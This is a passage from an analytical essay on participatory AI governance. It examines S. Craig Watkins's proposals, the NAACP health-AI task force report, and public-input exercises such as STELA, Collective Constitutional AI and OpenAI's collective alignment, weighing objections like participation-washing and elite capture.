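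The clearest case of community influence in this study happened before the researchers arrived. The city created its Equity Office in 2016 after a coalition of residents demonstrated that race largely determined disparities in health, income and quality of life. The office also followed the community's lead in defining its goal, which is that race should no longer predict how well people live. The coalition changed the city through political pressure, without being invited to co-design anything. Two of Watkins's co-authors, Zhang and Lee, have worked more directly with stakeholders in *Deliberating with AI*, a separate study that did not involve him.

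### From data rights to policy

Watkins's policy proposals began with control over personal data and a more AI-literate society, the second of which he told MIT News in 2022 would be an important lever for change. Both ideas return in a different form in *Building a Healthier Future* (2025), a report that the NAACP produced with the French drug company Sanofi. The NAACP is the oldest of the large American civil rights organisations. Watkins chaired the task force behind the report, and the publications page of *Designing AI for Social Fairness*, a Good Systems research project at his university, lists him as first author.

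The task force had six members. Four, including Watkins, were at the University of Texas, one was at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and one was Sanofi's head of science policy. None was there as a patient. The public took part mainly by submitting questions before a webinar and two conference panels, and the task force treated these, along with other conversations, as a "proxy" for the wider public's concerns. Three of the report's six themes deal with drug companies or clinical trials, and a group of patients might have chosen different ones.

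The NAACP has a better claim to speak for Black Americans than a university does, because its members can propose resolutions and vote on them. Its president writes in the foreword that proposals about AI have multiplied at the last two conventions. However, there is no mention of members voting on the task force's recommendations.

The most important recommendation is for each hospital or other health system to set up a review board of clinicians, data scientists and community representatives, which would approve every AI system before use. If the board could refuse approval, its community members would share in a real decision, unlike participants in the projects above. But the task force does not specify how many seats community members would hold or who would choose them. Two residents on a board of twelve could lose every vote. The Philadelphia residents in Arnstein's example of partnership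 were also a minority, but they could hold up a plan.

Elsewhere the task force cites research at the university's medical school in which people asked for community voices with enough authority to shut a system down, but its own governance framework does not include that power. Experts would carry out most of the other measures, which include fairness metrics, tests of each model's performance by group, audits after deployment and public annual reports on equity.

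The task force's main proposal for community engagement is to teach people about AI. It attributes low public trust partly to a lack of understanding. Education is useful, since patients who don't know that a hospital uses AI can't object to it. But people sent in questions about what recourse they would have if an AI system got their diagnosis wrong, and whether they could ask a doctor not to use AI at all. These read more like questions about patients' power than requests for an explanation of the technology, and a course in AI literacy would not give patients that power.

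The proposed rights would give patients some of the involvement Watkins argues for. Patients would have a right to know whether AI is used in their care, whether developers tested it on representative data and what risks it poses. They would also have "some degree of control" over their data, which is weaker than the complete control Watkins promised users of his own mental health tool in 2022. The task force does not explain the difference, though a promise about one small tool is much easier to keep than a rule for a whole health system. The task force also says patients should be included in decisions about how AI is used in their own care. This is closer to the entitlement argument than anything Watkins told Brown, but the task force gives no argument for it.

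NAACP's *Building a Healthier Future* (February 2026) turned the report into proposals for government. It calls for federal money for participatory design, including patient advisory groups, and for a right to opt out of "non-essential" AI where appropriate. The value of that right would depend on who decides what counts as essential. The proposals rely heavily on federal agencies and face a difficult climate. The Herald's *US group presses for equity-first AI standards in medicine* (2025) noted that the original report came out while companies and the government were cutting back diversity programmes.

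### A change of focus

The research project "Designing AI for Social Fairness" was previously called "Designing AI to Advance Racial Equity". The current Good Systems description mentions fairness, societal needs and community-centred design in transport, health and public services, but not race. Good Systems gives no reason for the change.

Watkins's recent work at the IC² Institute also has a different emphasis. In October 2025, the IC² Institute (2025) described its survey of safety-net staff, four medical AI projects it sponsors, and interviews with doctors who use AI. Its examples of bias are a model that works differently in rural and urban settings, and one trained on insured patients that is less reliable for the uninsured. The institute asks the teams it sponsors to report monthly on the faults they find in their systems, so the developers are responsible for spotting problems. In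 *Director's Message*, Watkins (2026) writes mostly about the new skills doctors need and the primacy of human judgement. He announces further projects with the university's medical school, its design department and Good Systems, but names no community group as a partner.

Watkins still writes about race, and the NAACP report appeared two months after the institute's article. Rural and uninsured patients are also affected communities in the ordinary sense, and many are Black or Latino. The bigger change is in whose knowledge the institute studies. In 2024 Watkins told Brown that developers should build AI with the people it affects, while the institute's newer research is mainly about how doctors work with AI.

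## Other participatory proposals and the objections to them

Participatory AI is any practice that gives people outside the development team a part in designing or governing an AI system. Proposals differ mainly over who takes part, what they decide and whether the developer must accept the result. Sasha Costanza-Chock demands the most, arguing in *Design Justice* (2020) that communities should lead design and control what it produces. In *Deliberating with AI* (2023), Zhang, Walker and colleagues had students and professors build models of graduate admissions. UT Austin's *Designing AI to Advance Racial Equity* lists that study among the publications of Watkins's project, though he did not co-write it. In *STELA* (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked members of four historically marginalised groups how chatbots should behave.

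AI companies have put similar questions to the general public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early exercise by Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later one.

| Proposal | Who takes part | What they decide | Does it bind the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watkins's advisory board | Mainly professionals who work with the community | Nothing; they advise | No |
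| Design Justice | The people affected, as leaders | The problem, the design and its use | Yes, because the community controls the project |
| Deliberating with AI | 9 master's students and 7 faculty members | Which facts about applicants a trial model uses | No |
| STELA | 44 people in the US, in groups for women and for Latino, African American and Southeast Asian people | Which chatbot replies are appropriate; researchers then write the rules | No |
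| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | Which principles a chatbot should follow | Only for a research model |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries | Which of four replies is best | No; staff choose which changes to adopt |

### Who controls the result

Costanza-Chock, who is trans, opens the book by describing an airport body scanner. An officer presses a button for male or female, and the machine compares the traveller with a standard body of that sex and flags any differences. As a result, officers repeatedly search trans travellers. This can happen without anyone intending it, so it closely resembles the harms Watkins describes. Costanza-Chock goes further than Watkins in proposing that designers facilitate work led by the community, and look for what the community already does well before they design anything new.

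This would satisfy the entitlement argument, and it suits a tenants' group that wants its own app. It is harder to apply to the scanner, because trans travellers are scattered across the country and a federal agency runs the machines. Most of the systems that worry Watkins, such as risk scores and hiring tools, also belong to institutions the affected community does not control. A community could lead the design of one of these systems only if the owner agreed or a legislature or court required it.

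*Deliberating with AI* is closer to co-design, although the participants' choices applied only to a trial model. Zhang and colleagues gave participants data on 2,207 past applicants to a master's programme, with 18 features for each, such as exam scores, work experience and ethnicity. Each person chose which features a model should use. The group then discussed each feature and decided by majority vote whether to include it, with a facilitator breaking ties. The researchers trained the model during the session, so participants could see how much weight it gave each feature and whom it would have admitted.

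The discussions produced the kind of knowledge Watkins hopes for. One student wanted to keep exam scores because working several jobs at college had hurt her grades, and a good score let her show what she could do. A professor found a colleague's case for the same exam hurtful because it ignored people such as a Blackfeet applicant in rural Montana. Participants drew good reasons for both sides from lived experience, but these did not settle the question. Some participants also looked beyond the model and proposed outreach, mentoring and funding to bring in a wider range of students. They had more trouble with the screen on fairness metrics, so the researchers moved the conversation to diversity and social class.

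### A representative public or the people harmed

A developer that wants outside views can ask a cross-section of the public or seek out the people its product is most likely to harm. Anthropic's post *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the team considered recruiting through groups such as Black in AI and LatinX in AI, but chose a representative sample as a manageable first step. The sample was meant to match US adults on age, gender, income and region, but not on race, because the survey company's tools did not allow it.

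Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements survived moderation. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they voted, and Huang and colleagues scored each statement:

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

They kept statements that scored above about 0.72, merged similar ones into 75 principles and trained a model on them. A statement with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other scores only 0.475 and is excluded, however large the first group is, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is not quite right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule.

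But the formula protects people who vote alike across many statements, and members of an affected community may not. Suppose that Black participants make up a tenth of each opinion group. If all of them oppose a statement and 95% of everyone else supports it, then 85.5% of each group agrees, and the statement passes with a score of 0.73. Now suppose they all want a rule against inferring race from skin colour, which only the African American participants in STELA raised, and 60% of everyone else agrees. The score is 0.41 and the rule fails. In both cases, the people who would bear the errors lose the vote.

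Something similar may have happened in the real vote. The organisers' 21 example statements included one that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and another that it should address historical injustices. Neither is among the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). An example about respecting non-Western perspectives is also missing, although the constitution written by Anthropic's staff has four principles on avoiding offence to people from non-Western or poorer countries. Without data on race, nobody can tell how Black participants voted on these statements.

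The public did show some sympathy for minorities, though. Participants mostly did not support a statement against training AI on diversity principles, and they backed a principle on accessibility for disabled people that had no counterpart in the staff's version. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the one trained on the staff's in all nine categories of a standard test, with a particularly large improvement for disability, and did about as well at language and maths. Anthropic calls the difference in bias small, and the team did not measure how closely the model followed its principles, which *C3AI* (2025) also points out. Still, the result suggests that a minority can get some of what it needs from a sympathetic public, though it can't count on this.

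Bergman and colleagues consulted the minorities directly in eight ninety-minute online discussions, where a moderator showed participants borderline chatbot replies and asked what was wrong with them. One chatbot had attributed the shortage of African Americans in tech to the digital divide, and the divide to "socio-economic factors". A participant called this partly correct, but objected that it left out how states "don't provide the same services to black schools". In responding to this example, the participant made Watkins's point about structural racism.

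The researchers turned such comments into 38 rules and compared them with the rules that developers had written for three chatbots. When they sorted the rules by theme, impartiality accounted for 21% of the STELA set, 4% of the set for DeepMind's Sparrow and none of the sets for Claude and Llama 2. The general public in Anthropic's exercise had also stressed impartiality more than the company's staff did. Both ways of choosing participants therefore led to an emphasis on impartiality, though the participants may have meant different things by it. The public's principles call for balanced information on all sides, whereas several STELA groups objected to chatbots that treat one culture as the norm. Forty-four people are too few to establish what four large groups think, but they can raise points that a vote would leave out.

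Choosing who votes matters most when people disagree about which errors are worse. In *Deliberating with AI*, nearly all the students preferred a model that admitted some people past committees had rejected. Faculty members were more worried about admitting someone who would fail. If the two groups had voted together, each as a block, the nine students would have outvoted the seven professors, and adding three more professors would have reversed the result.

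### Participation without power

No published criticism of Watkins's argument about AI appears to name him, so the objections that follow are to the kind of view he holds.

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which a developer gains credibility by involving people without giving them much influence. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, also worry that developers will co-opt participation. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes public input as a "legitimacy mechanism", a way to validate a chatbot's constitution as the judgement of the wider community instead of a small engineering team. Both criticisms would apply to this use of public input if the engineering team still made the decisions.

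The company exercises give them some support. Anthropic told participants that it would use the rules to "directly instruct" its chatbot's behaviour, but it trained a model on them only for research, and Claude continued to rely on the staff's constitution at the time. Belshaw, in *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, complains that affected communities had no decision-making power over the constitution Anthropic later adopted either.

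OpenAI went further with an exercise meant to change its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its products should behave. Participants ranked replies to prompts that the company had selected, and an AI model ranked the same replies according to the Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, but that average could hide a small group who disagreed with most of the Spec. Staff then decided which changes to adopt. They did not check the final proposals with participants, which the company lists as a limitation.

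The best reply is that advice can matter without binding anyone, as the residents' advice did in Denver. Developers can make advice harder to ignore by publishing what people asked for and explaining each refusal. OpenAI did part of this when it released its data and acknowledged setting aside some proposals. A community has more leverage if it owns something the developer needs. Birhane and colleagues discuss Māori efforts to keep control of recordings of their language, which a company would want for building speech software.

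Watkins's advisory board does not meet this objection, because it can only advise and has had no visible effect on the project's papers. The hospital review boards in the NAACP report would meet it if their community members could block a system.

### Who gets into the room

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò argues in *Elite Capture* (2022) that the better-placed members of a disadvantaged group tend to speak for it. Deferring to whoever is present can make this worse, because the people in the most trouble are rarely there.

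The exercises above illustrate the problem. The participants in *Deliberating with AI* were current students, so past committees had accepted all of them. Rejected applicants, the people harmed by any mistakes, took no part. Anthropic screened out people who had not recently read about or discussed generative AI, because pilot participants without that background had submitted confused statements. The screening was understandable, but it excluded people whom AI can still affect, such as job applicants who have never heard of generative AI but can be rejected by a hiring program.

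Better recruitment would help, though no panel can include everyone. Táíwò proposes judging participation by what it achieves for people who do not take part. He argues that when lead contaminated the water in Flint, Michigan, residents needed it removed, not someone to center their experience. They worked with scientists to prove that the lead was there. This example fits well with Watkins's emphasis on knowledge, but it is in some tension with the idea that centering a community is valuable in itself.

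The advisory board only partly answers this objection. The co-founder of a clinic is the sort of person Táíwò would expect to find on such a board, although a co-founder may know more about patients in general than any one patient does. Who sat on the board would hardly matter if the project's tools prevented suicides, but there is no evidence so far that they do.

### Elected bodies

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2023) argues that broad participation in AI governance largely duplicates existing institutions, and that it takes a lot of time and money, which can create injustices of its own. He prefers improving the democratic quality of the agencies that carry out collective decisions. Bergman and colleagues offer him some support. They had outside experts check the STELA rules against legal and human rights standards. The experts found tensions, and Bergman and colleagues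 concluded that deferring to experts may sometimes be a necessary corrective.

In April 2025, the elected council of Austin, Watkins's home city, unanimously passed a resolution that bars the city from using AI for real-time surveillance and automated policing and requires annual audits of its AI systems, according to the City of Austin's *Community in the Loop*. None of the exercises above achieved as much. But the city also credits local groups with getting the resolution passed, including Measure, a racial equity nonprofit. Elected bodies may be the right place to make these decisions, but they may need outside pressure to act.

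Officials do not always hear from residents without such groups. At a Good Systems symposium, a city official acknowledged a long history of "well-founded mistrust" of the city, the Austin Chronicle reported. When Austin held a meeting in November 2025 to involve residents in its AI rules, it scheduled thirty minutes for listening to them, after an hour of introductions and talks. A city council also has little control over a private hiring platform, and federal agencies have retreated from enforcing disparate-impact law.

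The advisory board easily withstands Himmelreich's objection because it advises a research project and takes no authority away from elected officials. Its lack of power is an advantage here, though it was a weakness against the charge of participation-washing.

### General-purpose models

Residents in Denver could describe the shopkeepers on their streets, but it is much less clear what anyone should tell the developer of a language model that millions of people will use for unrelated purposes. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue that participation depends on context, which general-purpose models lack. They propose a layer between the general model and its applications, where people affected by AI in one field, such as clinical care, could shape data and rules for many products.

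Others have begun to build participatory tools. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) combines data from community members with experts' judgements to create a test for health chatbots. *Positive Alignment* describes a design that connects a general model to small models representing particular communities, and lets developers add new ones without retraining the general model. Both are promising, but somebody still has to choose the communities. Bergman and colleagues ask how many groups a developer would have to consult, and leave the question open.

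A cheaper proposal is to have AI agents play the participants. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* says that such agents can give a rough overview of different communities but cannot replace reading the research and talking to experts. Even an accurate simulation would satisfy only the knowledge argument, because simulating patients gives real patients no say.

Watkins's board largely avoids the problem of scale because it advises on one use for one population. But if the project builds on a general-purpose language model, it inherits choices the board had no part in.

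### Saying no

Members of a community disagree with each other, and some may not want the system at all. Participation exercises usually leave little room to say so. In Anthropic's exercise, the Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that could not serve as principles for a chatbot's behaviour. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method did not cover decisions about governance, and warn that it could distract people from them. OpenAI's participants could rank four replies, but not object to the product. By contrast, every participant in *Deliberating with AI* opposed fully automated admissions, and they could say so before anyone had built such a system.

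Legislatures and juries also face disagreement and have rules for reaching a decision, so disagreement is not a decisive objection. Refusal is harder to handle. If any member of a community could veto a system, very little would get built, including things that other members badly want. For example, some parents might welcome a tool that identifies young people at risk of suicide, which others might see as surveillance. A developer would need to agree in advance who can refuse and by what majority, and to ask before spending much money.

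Watkins wants communities involved from the choice of problem onwards, when their refusal could still stop a project. His own advisory board was formed after the team already had its grant to build language models, so the board could have asked for a different tool but probably could not have asked for no tool at all.
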